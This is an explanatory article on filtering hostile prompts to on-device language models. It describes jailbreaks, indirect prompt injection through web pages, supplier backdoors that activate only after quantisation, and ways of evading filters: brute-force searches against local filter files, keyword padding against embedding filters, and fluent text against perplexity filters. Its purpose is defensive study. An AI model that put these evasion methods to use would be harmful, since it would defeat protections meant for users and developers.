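# Adversarial input validation for on-device language models

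## Local language models, hostile prompts and filters

An on-device model is a language model that runs on the user's own hardware, usually a phone or laptop, rather than on a provider's server. An adversarial prompt is text that someone writes to make a model do what its developer or user does not want. Input validation checks text for such prompts before the model processes it. The check is done by an input filter, which may be a set of fixed rules, a statistical test or a small trained classifier, and which can block or alter the text. On a phone, the filter shares memory, battery and processor time with the model it protects, so much of the engineering concerns how much protection a small, quick check can give.

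### What runs on a phone in late 2026

Developers give a model's size in parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that the model uses to compute its answers. A flagship phone from Samsung, Google or Motorola can run a compressed model of up to roughly 4 billion parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Apple's AFM 3 Core, introduced in June 2026, has 3 billion. Google's counterpart is Gemini Nano, which Android offers to apps as a shared service. It had reached more than 140 million devices by April, according to McCullough's *Gemma 4* (2026). The next version, Gemini Nano 4, comes in Fast and Full variants, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026).

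Some on-device models are much larger but use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, but the phone or laptop keeps them in flash storage and loads only those needed for a given prompt, so 1 to 4 billion are active at any moment. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) announced a model with 24 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, the largest in a family that starts at 230 million.

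Memory is the tight constraint, and the usual way around it is quantisation: storing the model's numbers at lower precision. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy replaces each weight with the nearest of sixteen allowed values. Take a group of 64 weights that run from −0.30 to +0.30. Sixteen evenly spaced levels across that range lie 0.04 apart, so a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.14, and the model carries an error of 0.01 at that spot from then on. Each group also needs a little extra storage to record where its levels lie, which brings the real cost to about 4.5 bits per weight in one common format. Size in gigabytes is then roughly the number of parameters in billions, times bits per weight, divided by eight. A 3-billion-parameter model shrinks from 6 GB to about 1.7 GB. (The rule agrees well with Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), which gives about 1 GB for a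 1.7-billion-parameter text model at 4 bits.)

PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight but 3.9 GB at just over one bit. By the company's figures, the smaller version fits on an iPhone 17 Pro, whose 12 GB of memory must also hold the operating system and other apps. *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts a model as small if it fits in 8 GB after quantisation, including the working memory for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

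### Why vendors run models locally

Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation lists the usual reasons for running a language model on the device: sensitive data stays there, features work offline, and running the model costs less. Chang, Yan and Darra (2025) point out in *On-device GenAI APIs as part of ML Kit* that app developers pay no extra charge for each call.

A local model avoids the trip to a server, but it can still be slow because its speed depends on the device. On a Pixel 9 Pro, Chang and colleagues measured 510 tokens per second for processing input and 11 for generating output. At those rates, a 2,000-token article takes about four seconds to process, and a 100-token summary takes about nine more to generate. A filter that runs on the same chip before the model starts adds to that wait.

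Xu, Li and colleagues note in *A Survey* (2025) that phones hold location data, contacts, messages and browsing histories. Keeping this data private is a good reason to run a language model on the phone, but a model with access to the data is also worth attacking.

### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

Adversarial prompts come in two main kinds, and the difference lies in who writes them.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user enters to get content the developer meant to withhold. Suppose a developer has set a homework app's model to give hints but never full answers. If a pupil wraps the exercise in a made-up story and the model writes out the full solution as part of the story, the pupil has jailbroken the app. This does little harm, but people use the same kind of disguise to request content that developers withhold for better reasons.

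In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that the model reads while doing something for the user. For example, the owner of a recipe page might plant a sentence asking AI assistants to recommend a certain frying pan. If someone asks their phone to summarise the recipe, the summary could then include an advertisement for the pan, and the user may never notice the injection.

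A filter can look for requests for homework solutions by their subject, because they touch on something the developer has ruled out. But a filter that looks only for dangerous topics will pass the frying pan example, since a sentence praising a pan is harmless in itself. The problem is that the instruction came from a web page.

### What rounding does to trained refusals

The oldest defence against jailbreaks is to train the model to refuse certain requests. Earlier work, summarised by Kaya (2026) in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that refusals are concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity. If refusals depend on so little, the small rounding errors that quantisation introduces across billions of weights might disrupt them. According to *MOMAT* (2026), rounding shrinks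 the distances by which a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, which leaves quantised models far more open to jailbreaks.

The measured effects are less dramatic and go in both directions. Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three chat models, each of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with their 16-bit originals, prompt by prompt. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of the requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, while Llama-3.2-3B did not change. In another test, which used 400 jailbreak prompts without supplying any of the answer, only Llama changed. It became more cautious, complying with 45.0% of the prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. However, the 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests whose wording resembled a jailbreak, so the improvement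 is smaller than it looks. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

Kaya tested whether any error of that size would have the same effect by adding shuffled copies of the real rounding error, or random noise, of equal size. These moved the models a few points in either direction and averaged close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real error up or down, the change in behaviour scaled almost in proportion. The effect therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding error in a particular build. Neither the number of bits per weight nor the loss in general language quality predicted it.

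Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found similarly mixed results. Their copy of Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests at 16 bits, 19.0% in one 4-bit format and 11.0% in another. With 300 requests per run, those differences from the 16-bit result amount to 13 and 11 requests, too few to support a firm conclusion. The rate for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 56.7% to 77.6% in the worse of the two formats, but 42% of its answers there were incoherent, so the model was breaking down generally.

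An audit by Kadadekar, which Kaya cites, found larger effects, with refusal rates changing by up to 57 points in some builds, including some at 2 or 3 bits. No build in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed by more than 3 points. This is somewhat reassuring for people who run models on laptops, since Q4_K_M is the default in the popular program Ollama and, judging by download statistics, the format most users run, according to *GreenBench* (2026).

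Kaya's tests provide little evidence about phones. Apple compresses its models with quantisation-aware training, in which the model is trained with simulated rounding, and Kaya did not test vendors' builds made this way. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, reports that this method tends to weaken safety training. It also reports that results for ordinary rounding after training are inconclusive, and that small models vary more than large ones. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, and otherwise testing each compressed build against its original. Developers who cannot predict whether compression will make a model refuse more or less often also have reason not to rely on refusals alone.

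### One request through the chain

The alternative is to put checks around the model. In the recipe example, the user types a request for a summary, and the app fetches the page.

The input filter runs first. It has to examine the page as well as the request, because the request is harmless and the planted sentence is in the page. If the filter flags the text, the app can stop there or remove the suspicious part. Otherwise, the main model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page as a single text, and writes a summary. The output filter then checks the summary before it reaches the user or another program. If the summary passes, it appears on the screen.

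Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, describe input and output filtering as separate decisions, one about admitting a request and one about releasing an answer, and argue that neither can replace the other. An input filter can keep hostile text from reaching the model, but it has to predict what the text would do. Without one, the app in effect admits every request. An output filter can check the actual answer, but only after the phone has done the work of generating it.

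The checks also work better when they share information. Zhou and colleagues built such a chain for small models, with a step that looks up reference documents before the model answers. When they withheld those documents from the output check, its accuracy in deciding which answers to release fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Context could also matter in the recipe example, where a recommendation for a frying pan looks odd only beside a request for a summary.

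Commercial systems follow the same order. Google's documentation shows safety checks before and after Gemini Nano runs. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that, similarly, small safety models on a Mac appear to screen the request before the main model writes.

### How a filter differs from a trained refusal

Developers tend to use both safety training and filters, which are easy to confuse. Google (2024) describes Gemini Nano's safety training as one layer of protection, with separate signals checking inputs and outputs.

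Unlike training, a filter doesn't change the model's weights, which makes it much easier to revise. Zhou and colleagues keep their system's rules and thresholds in a configuration file, so a developer can respond to a new kind of attack without retraining anything. The developer can also replace the main model and keep the filter. Quantising the main model doesn't affect a separate filter, but a developer who compresses a guard model (a trained classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe) should test that too.

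An input filter can block hostile text before the main model processes it. A model that relies on refusal must process the text first, so the text can influence whether it refuses. Refusal training also mostly covers forbidden content, so it may not stop a hostile prompt that asks for something normally allowed, such as recommending a frying pan. However, the main model is usually far larger than any filter a phone can run alongside it, and may recognise a disguised request that a small classifier misses.

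Who supplies each layer also depends on how the developer gets the model. Developers who call Gemini Nano through Android get Google's filters with it, while those who build an app around downloaded open weights get whatever refusal behaviour remains after compression and have to add the other layers themselves. *MOMAT* notes that quantised models on local hardware typically run with no separate safety model and no server-side monitoring.

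### Counting the errors

A filter can fail by letting attacks through or by blocking people who meant no harm, and each failure has its own measure. Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts to an app that has an input filter but no output filter. The input filter blocks 90 of the attacks and 20 of the harmless prompts.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The share of blocked prompts that were harmless is a different measure, here 20 out of 110, or 18%. It depends on how many attacks the tester included, and would be much higher in an app where attacks are rare.

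Suppose a filter is tested on 100 attacks and misses ten, and the main model refuses four of those and complies with six. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so it is 6%, even though the filter missed 10%. This rate measures the filter and the main model together, so a change in the main model can change it while the filter stays the same. A sample of 100 is also small, and six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%.

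The main model also refuses some harmless prompts, and the filter's false positive rate does not include these refusals. Before quantisation, Kaya's three models wholly or partly refused between 17% and 26% of 250 safe prompts from a test for exaggerated caution. They would presumably refuse everyday requests less often, but a user who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the filter or the main model.

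The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack, and this choice can matter more than the sample size. For the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit copy, Kaya estimated the share of harmful replies in the eight-token test twice, once using another language model as judge and once by labeling a sample himself. The estimate was 21.1% with the automatic judge and 38.3% with his own labels. Many of the replies hit a length limit just as they began to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, but the automatic judge tended not to because they contained no harmful content yet.

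## Deciding which attacker the filter is meant to stop

A filter that works well against one attacker can be useless against another, so developers need to decide whom they want to stop before they choose a filter. The three main attackers are the device's owner, who wants content that the developer withholds; an outsider, who writes text that the model will read; and a supplier, who distributes a tampered model.

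### The owner, the outsider and the supplier

The pupil who gets full solutions out of the homework app is attacking as the device's owner. Here the filter serves the developer, and perhaps the pupil's teacher, against the wishes of the person holding the phone. If someone asks for help with hurting other people, the filter also serves the possible victims. Either way, the attacker controls the hardware and can often remove the filter or go around it. (A company laptop is different, because an administrator can lock settings that the employee would like to change.)

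The person who planted the frying pan advertisement in a recipe page is an outsider. In this case, the filter protects the phone's user, who has good reason to keep it. The outsider has no access to the phone, so they cannot remove the filter, and they usually never learn whether the planted sentence worked.

The attacker can also be a supplier who alters an openly published model and uploads the result for others to download. The filter again protects the user, who believes the model is an ordinary one. The supplier may have altered or disabled a filter that comes in the same download as the model, but cannot change one that comes with the app or the operating system.

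### What possession of the device gives an attacker

An offline filter's files must be stored on the device. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* describes a researcher's download logs from April 2026, in which Chrome downloaded smaller models for text safety and prompt routing alongside the main one. Someone who has a filter's files can run it outside the app and see the exact score it gives each prompt. If the filter is a trained classifier, they can also use its weights to calculate which changes in wording would lower the score. Encrypting the files makes this harder, but the device must decrypt them to use the filter.

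An attacker who has the device can also test as many prompts as they like in private. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 135 milliseconds per check for a filter running on phones. At that rate, one phone can check about 640,000 prompts a day. Suppose each disguised version of a request has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the filter. The chance that at least one of *n* versions passes is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 versions. The phone can check that many in less than seven minutes.

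Real attempts resemble one another, so their chances of success are not independent, and the search could take much longer. The main model may also refuse a prompt that passes the filter. But an attacker who has the files can test prompts on the filter alone, then run the slower main model only on those that pass.

The owner of a device also has no account to lose. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can notice thousands of similar blocked requests from one customer and suspend the account. On a phone in flight mode, nobody else sees the attempts, and the developer may learn of a weakness only if someone reports it.

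Outsiders can get most of these advantages without touching the victim's phone. They can buy the same model of phone or install the same app, test attacks on their own copy, and publish one that worked. If the vendor ships one filter to everyone, that attack has a good chance of passing on other devices. It may still fail because each user's request puts different text around the planted instruction.

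### Filters in the system and filters in an app

Google's checks on Gemini Nano in Android and Apple's system-level filters run outside the app, so the app's developer cannot leave them out, and the device's owner cannot avoid them by switching to another app that calls the same model. To remove them, the owner would have to defeat the operating system's protections.

However, the owner can download another model instead of using the system's. Phones that run Gemini Nano can often run openly published models of a similar size. So even if the operating system enforces a filter that stops an owner from getting certain content out of the system's model, the owner may still be able to get that content from another model on the same phone.

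An app has less control over even its own model when the weights are openly published, because anyone can download them and run them in a different program without the filter. Nakka and colleagues gave their Android chat app a switch for turning the filter off, so that they could compare answers with and without it. Other developers will leave out the switch, but their filters are still only a step in the app's code, and the model works without the filter.

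An app's filter is still useful. Many people will not bother to install another program to avoid it, and it can stop a child from stumbling on something unsuitable. It also protects users from outsiders, since those users want to keep it. But a developer cannot rely on it to keep certain content from determined device owners, because they can skip it.

### Models that misbehave only after rounding

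Nakka and colleagues describe an attack in which a supplier publishes a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantises it. The idea comes from Egashira and colleagues, who produced this effect in small open models such as Phi-2 and Gemma.

The attack is possible because rounding discards information. In the earlier rounding example, every weight between 0.12 and 0.16 becomes 0.14. Two models can therefore differ at full precision, one refusing harmful requests and the other complying, yet round to the same 4-bit copy. If that copy complies, someone who tests only the full-precision model that refuses will miss it.

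This rounding error pushes the model in a direction the supplier chose, unlike the ordinary ones Kaya measured. Kaya's advice to test each compressed build against its original also helps against this attack, if the tests happen to cover the behaviour the supplier changed.

In the version that Nakka and colleagues call an Open Knowledge Attack, a user downloads the compressed model to a phone and notices that it refuses little or nothing. The user starts asking directly for harmful information, without a jailbreak, and gradually develops malicious intentions, so a person the supplier deceived becomes a hostile owner.

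The threat model assumes that last step, and the assumption weakens the case for the filter. An innocent user would keep the filter, but a user who has come to want harmful content could move the model to an app without a filter. Nakka and colleagues also call the threat very severe because of the huge number of people who use both AI and smartphones. That number sets an upper limit on how many people could be affected, but it isn't evidence of how many would download a tampered model.

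The demonstration also used untampered models, Phi-2 and RedPajama, which had weak refusals to begin with. Without a filter, they gave unsafe answers to 86% and 88% of 50 plainly worded harmful requests. The filter blocked the examples in the demonstration, which suggests that a separate check can make up for missing refusals, whatever the cause.

A separate filter still works here because its verdict does not depend on the main model's weights. If an app used the main model to check its own input, the supplier would control both the verdict and the answer.

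The protection covers only harm that is visible in the request. A supplier could train a model to slip advertisements into ordinary summaries or security holes into ordinary code. The user's request would be harmless, so an input filter would have nothing to find. An output filter might catch the result, but only if its developer had thought to look for that kind of tampering.

### Chrome's built-in model

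Since version 148, Chrome has let web pages send prompts through the Prompt API to a copy of Gemini Nano on the visitor's computer. Google planned to turn the API on for all desktop users, according to the release notice by Bogadi (2026), in *Intent to Ship*.

The security company TrendAI objects in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that Chrome installs a 4.27 GB model on suitable desktops without asking. It says any site with an encrypted (HTTPS) connection, as most now have, can then run the model with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. TrendAI has a commercial reason to exaggerate the risk, but Google's documentation supports much of its account.

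If the model is not yet on the computer, Google requires visitors to click, tap or press a key on a page before the page can start a session (Google, 2024). Once the model is there, a site can start a session immediately. TrendAI is therefore right about the missing consent prompt, since clicking on a page hardly counts as agreeing to run a language model.

MDN's *Prompt API*, on Mozilla's reference site for web developers, instead lists recent interaction with the page as a requirement for starting every session. But WPT's *Language Model Create User Activation*, a test that browser makers share, passes only if a session starts without recent interaction once the model is available. The test page has received an interaction earlier, so the test doesn't show whether a session can start on a page the visitor has never touched. Google's documentation suggests that it can.

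The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *Prompt API*, confirms the restriction to HTTPS sites. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) adds that content from another site inside a frame, such as an embedded advertisement, can use the model only if the host page allows it. TrendAI's summary omits this limit. The computer also needs 22 GB of free disk space and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or both 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores.

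A website can trigger the download of Chrome's on-device AI model by making the first call to one of the browser's AI functions, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). In a new browser profile, even checking whether the model is available can sometimes trigger it. The Next Web's *Chrome is putting things on your computer you never agreed to* (2026), citing CNET, reported that the model arrives with no prompt or notification. Users can now remove it by switching off on-device AI in Chrome's settings, according to Mehrotra's *Google quietly rewrote Chrome’s AI documentation* (2026). Deleting the files by hand does not stop Chrome from downloading them again. Company administrators can block the download, or block only websites' use of the model.

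Google's guides to the API describe neither a usage indicator nor a rate limit, which is consistent with TrendAI's account but doesn't prove it. In W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), reviewers at W3C, the web standards body, had already worried about sites using visitors' computers to answer other people's prompts. Domenic Denicola, a Google engineer, pointed out several errors in a reply there and said that the specification did address misuse of computing power. The reviewers withdrew their assessment to redo it, so it is weak evidence for either side.

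Chrome could have asked users for permission. *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Opera's similar feature lets users control permissions separately for each site.

An input filter would do little about the risk that TrendAI describes. Google states in its request for the W3C review that the model has no access to the user's local data, so a hostile site that calls it gains computing power but not the visitor's messages. The site's prompts may be harmless, in which case a filter would let them through. A permission prompt or rate limit would be a better defence.

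Filtering matters more when an honest developer gives the model somebody else's text. For example, Google suggests building a browser extension that extracts contact details from web pages. The developer has to put text from the page into the prompt, along with anything an outsider has hidden there. A planted instruction could make the extension save the wrong phone number for a business. Denicola argued that prompt injection was not a concern because developers supply the prompts, and the API gives outside web content no way to insert its own. That is true of the interface, but in this case the developer inserts the outside content.

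It is unclear whether Chrome itself would check that text. Chromium's *text safety model metadata.proto*, a file in the browser's open-source code, provides for a separate safety model that can examine requests and responses, with settings for each feature. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* recommend passing a model's output through safety filters where possible. *Writing Assistance APIs*, Denicola's early draft of a related standard, allows a browser to withhold a summary that it detects as harmful. None of these documents establishes that Chrome filters calls to the Prompt API.

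Developers who add their own filter face a further problem because they don't control the model behind it. In the discussion under Bogadi's notice, Reilly Grant of the Chrome team stated the policy: "The browser picks the model." Chrome replaces the model with new versions, and a site's code cannot detect which version is running. Microsoft planned to offer the same interface in its Edge browser with a different model. A developer may therefore test a filter with one model while users run it with another.

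### What filtering can achieve against each attacker

| Attacker | Where the filter sits | What filtering can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | In an app, beside openly published weights | Discourages casual misuse inside the app. The owner can run the same weights without it. |
| Owner | In the operating system | Restricts the system's own model unless the owner defeats the system's protections or finds a prompt that passes. The owner can still download another model. |
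| Outsider whose text the model reads | In the app, browser or operating system | Can block planted instructions for a user who wants the filter there. The outsider cannot remove it but can practise on another copy. |
| Outsider whose website calls the browser's model | In the browser | Can block harmful requests and answers, but does not stop the site from using the visitor's computing power. |
| Supplier of a tampered model | In the same download as the model | Nothing the user can rely on, because the supplier may have altered the filter too. |
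| Supplier of a tampered model | In an app or operating system from a different source | Can block harmful requests that the model would answer. An input filter misses bad answers to harmless requests. |

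## Checking and cleaning the text with fixed rules

The simplest input filters need no guard model. They measure the text, rewrite it in a standard form or compare it with a list, and the same text always gets the same result. In Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, engineers recommend starting with deterministic protections because their guarantees are easier to audit. (The talk's own examples are removing private data from prompts and asking the user to confirm risky actions, rather than searching text for attacks.)

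The first check is a length limit, because it caps the work for every later step. Normalisation, which rewrites the text into one standard form, has to come before any search for particular words, because a search finds only exact matches.

### Length and format

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can handle at once. An Apple engineer gives the window of Apple's on-device model as 4K tokens in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a 2026 thread on the company's developer forum. Divya Ravi, an iOS engineer, adds in the same thread that the input and the answer share this space, and that developers must deal with any overflow themselves. However, the sample code in Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) shows a window of 8,192 tokens. The size may depend on the device, since Apple tells developers to adapt their apps to the hardware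 using its new functions for reading the window size and counting tokens. An app should therefore look up the limit when it runs.

If an app with a 4,096-token context window reserves 300 tokens for its instructions and 500 for the answer, 3,296 remain for the user's request and the recipe page. If they don't fit, the app can reject the page, split it or cut it short, but the filter and the model must get the same text. If the filter checks only the first 1,000 tokens and the model processes 3,000, a sentence planted near the end reaches the model unchecked.

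Format limits restrict what kind of text the app accepts. A restaurant app that asks for the size of a party can accept only a whole number from 1 to 20, which leaves no room for an instruction. Free text is harder to restrict. An app that summarises web pages can at least remove comments, scripts and hidden elements before passing the page to the model, but this won't remove an instruction planted in the visible text.

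Developers can also set a format for the values that a model passes to other software. Apple's engineer writes in the forum thread that these values always follow that format. Ravi disagrees and advises developers to check them anyway. Even a guaranteed format would not make a value correct, so the browser extension for contact details could still save a well-formed but wrong phone number.

### One standard form for the characters

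Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often allows several ways to store what looks like the same text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters are the same to a reader, such as Ç stored as one character or as a C followed by a separate cedilla. Compatibility equivalents represent the same underlying characters but may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5, or the extra-wide Latin letters that Japanese software uses and their ordinary forms.

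NFC and NFKC are the two forms most useful to a filter. NFC resolves the canonical differences and joins letters to their accents where possible. NFKC does the same and also replaces compatibility characters with their plain versions.

The harmless request below contains four oddities. The "fi" in the first word is a single joined character, the C is extra wide, the é is made of two characters, and "near" contains a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen.

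| Step | Text (the dot stands for the zero-width space) | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| As received | ﬁnd a Ｃafé ne·ar me | 20 |
| After NFC | ﬁnd a Ｃafé ne·ar me | 19 |
| After NFKC | find a Café ne·ar me | 20 |
| After deleting the zero-width space | find a Café near me | 19 |

A rule that looks for the word "find" first matches in the third row, and one that looks for "near" matches only in the last. The count goes up as well as down because NFKC splits the joined "fi" into two letters. NFKC can also expand a single Japanese square character into four, so an app should check the length again after normalising.

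NFKC can also change the meaning of text. If a pupil asks the homework app for the value of 2⁵, NFKC changes 2⁵ to 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and the related form NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". In its online guidance, it recommends NFC for general text and suggests the two lossy forms, NFKC and NFKD, for restricted uses such as identifiers, including user names and web addresses.

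One way around this is to give the model the NFC text and have the filter check both that text and an NFKC copy, blocking the request if either fails. The pupil's question then reaches the model intact, and a forbidden word in extra-wide letters still matches the list. The filter has to check the NFC text as well as the copy, because the model never receives the copy.

The app should also normalise the prompt after putting it together. Joining two pieces of normalised text can produce a string that is not normalised, for instance when the second piece starts with an accent that belongs on the last letter of the first. In Apple's framework, developers can clean the text in a function that runs just before each call to the model. According to *Secure your app*, this function runs for new user requests and again at each step of a longer task, so it also covers a web page that the model fetches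 halfway through. Its changes last for only one step, so the app has to reapply them at the next.

Normalisation removes some disguises from an attack, but it has no effect on text made up entirely of unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. An attack written in ordinary English therefore passes through unchanged.

It also leaves look-alike letters unchanged. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* explains that a Latin B and a Greek Beta look the same in most fonts but are different letters with different lower-case forms. Rejecting any text that mixes alphabets would block ordinary writing, because people who write in other scripts often use Latin letters, as in the FAQ's example of an Arabic phrase containing "RSS". A rule against mixing Latin with Greek or Cyrillic letters within a single word would inconvenience fewer people.

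### Invisible characters and text direction

NFC and NFKC both leave the zero-width space in place, so invisible characters need a separate rule. Deleting the zero-width space from an English sentence does no harm, but deleting other invisible characters can change a word. Persian uses an invisible non-joiner to stop neighbouring letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) cites a word that means "a letter" with the non-joiner and "names of" without it. If a Persian speaker asks for help with a letter and the app deletes the non-joiner, the model gets a different request. Sinhala uses an invisible joiner in the name Sri Lanka, and deleting it distorts the first syllable.

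The Consortium allows the joiner and non-joiner in identifiers only where the script needs them, such as between letters that would otherwise connect. It says that excluding a character from identifiers does not affect its use in general text. Developers can still apply the idea to general text by keeping both characters in the contexts that the Consortium lists and deleting them elsewhere, such as in the middle of an English word. They would also need an exception for emoji, many of which consist of several characters linked by joiners.

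Text direction is harder to clean up. Computers store text in reading order, and display software lays out Latin letters from left to right and Arabic or Hebrew letters from right to left. The software can lay out a sentence in one script from the letters alone. But when a Hebrew sentence contains an English product name, a phone number or brackets, the writer may need invisible direction controls to keep each part in its proper place.

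Unicode's text-direction controls can make the displayed order of text differ from the stored order. The Unicode Consortium lists them, along with hidden and look-alike characters, as a known way to mislead readers. But an app that deletes them all can scramble a legitimate Arabic or Hebrew message by moving a bracket or swapping the parts of a number range. It is safer to delete or flag only the controls that force a direction regardless of the letters, which ordinary messages rarely need, and to keep those that separate a phrase from the text around it.

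### Blocklists and allowlists

Once the text is in a standard form, the app can compare it with a blocklist of words or patterns to reject, or with an allowlist of what to accept.

Blocklists are fast, and anyone can see why they blocked something. But Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, note that synonyms, unusual spellings and paraphrases get past them easily. No reasonable blocklist would stop the frying pan advertisement, either. The researchers add that keyword lists produce few false positives, but that depends on the list. If a developer adds "shoot" to stop questions about weapons, the filter will also block someone who asks how to shoot a portrait in low light.

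An allowlist can be much stricter. In Apple's talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a safety engineer suggests letting users choose only from built-in prompts, which gives the developer complete control over the prompts. For an app that generates trivia questions, the talk suggests a list of forbidden keywords or, more robustly, a trained classifier.

Built-in prompts stop the device's owner from typing a disguised request into the app, but they offer much less protection against an outsider. A "Summarise this page" button always sends the same approved request, but the page sent with it can contain anything.

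### Accepting only questions close to approved ones

An app that needs free text can use a looser allowlist, which accepts any question similar enough to a set of approved examples. Rzepka and colleagues at Hokkaido University tested this for a system that answers questions about Japanese export controls. They mainly wanted to stop people from using an expensive model for free to ask about other subjects, but their test questions also included dangerous requests.

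The filter uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers embedded 86 questions written by an export-control expert and averaged the results. The filter measures the cosine similarity between each new question's embedding and that average. The similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter refuses any question that scores below a threshold.

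Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average embedding of the approved questions is (0.9, 0.3). An unrelated question at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.32 to that average, so a threshold of 0.7 would exclude it. If someone adds export-control terms to the question and its embedding moves to (0.6, 0.8), the similarity rises to 0.82 and the question passes.

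To find out how often this happens, the researchers put one to five random terms from a trade-control vocabulary in front of each question that the system should refuse. They compared the average-based filter with a simple classifier trained on the 86 approved questions and 86 unrelated ones. The table shows the share of 336 unwanted questions that each method refused.

| Embedding model | Average, 1 term added | Average, 5 terms added | Classifier, 1 term added | Classifier, 5 terms added |
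|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| bge-m3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
| sentence-bert-base | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.5% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the average-based filter resists added keywords better than the classifier, but in this test it did so only with the largest embedding model, bge-multilingual-gemma2. With each of the other four, the classifier refused more of the unwanted questions, often by a wide margin. On a second set of just 34 questions, the average-based filter also refused more with the Japanese BERT model once the researchers had added four or five terms. They suggest that extra terms dilute a question and move it away from the tight cluster of approved ones, but with most of the smaller models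 the terms evidently moved questions closer to the cluster.

This is a problem for phones, because the only model that made the method work also needs the most computation. On a MacBook with 64 GB of memory, it usually took about ten times as long as the sentence-BERT model, and the researchers warn that many computers could not run it quickly enough.

The researchers also don't report how often the filter wrongly refused approved questions. This matters because a filter that refused everything would score 100% in every column. They chose the threshold for its accuracy on the same 86 approved questions that they had averaged, so even a good result on those questions would be weak evidence of how the filter handles new ones.

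The same gap makes their language test hard to interpret. They translated 34 unwanted questions into English, and the average-based filter refused all of them with three of the five embedding models, one of which was trained only on Japanese. That model may place all English text far from the Japanese examples, in which case the filter would also refuse an exporter's proper question in English.

Averaging the approved examples suits an app with one narrow subject, but a general assistant's examples would cover so many subjects that their average would not be close to any of them.

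### Perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers showed that automated searches could produce working jailbreaks that looked like random fragments of words and punctuation. Perplexity filters were an early response. They need a language model to score the text, but it doesn't have to be trained on attacks.

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how unexpected a text of n tokens is:

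perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

Here p is the probability of each token, and the sum runs over all n tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.25, each logarithm is about −1.386 and the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4, which means each token is as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. Ordinary prose scores low because it has many predictable words, while a string of unrelated fragments scores high, so a threshold between the two catches gibberish.

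The average can hide a short stretch of gibberish in a long text. If 80 tokens each have a probability of 0.25 and the last 20 each have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 12, even though the last 20 tokens alone have a perplexity of 1,000. A filter can deal with this by scoring the text in short windows.

It has no such remedy for attacks in fluent language. The made-up story that gets full solutions out of the homework app and a sentence recommending a frying pan are both easy to predict word by word. Attackers can write such text by hand or have another language model write it. Harmless text can also get high scores if it contains serial numbers, unusual names or languages that the scoring model knows poorly. A perplexity filter is therefore of little use as a main defence today, though it may still catch crude automated attempts.

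### How researchers got past Apple's filters

In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, Apple says it applies guardrails to both the input and the output of its on-device model. The developer's instructions, the prompts and the model's calls to other software count as input. The output guardrails are supposed to block harmful answers even when someone has crafted a prompt to get past the input guardrails.

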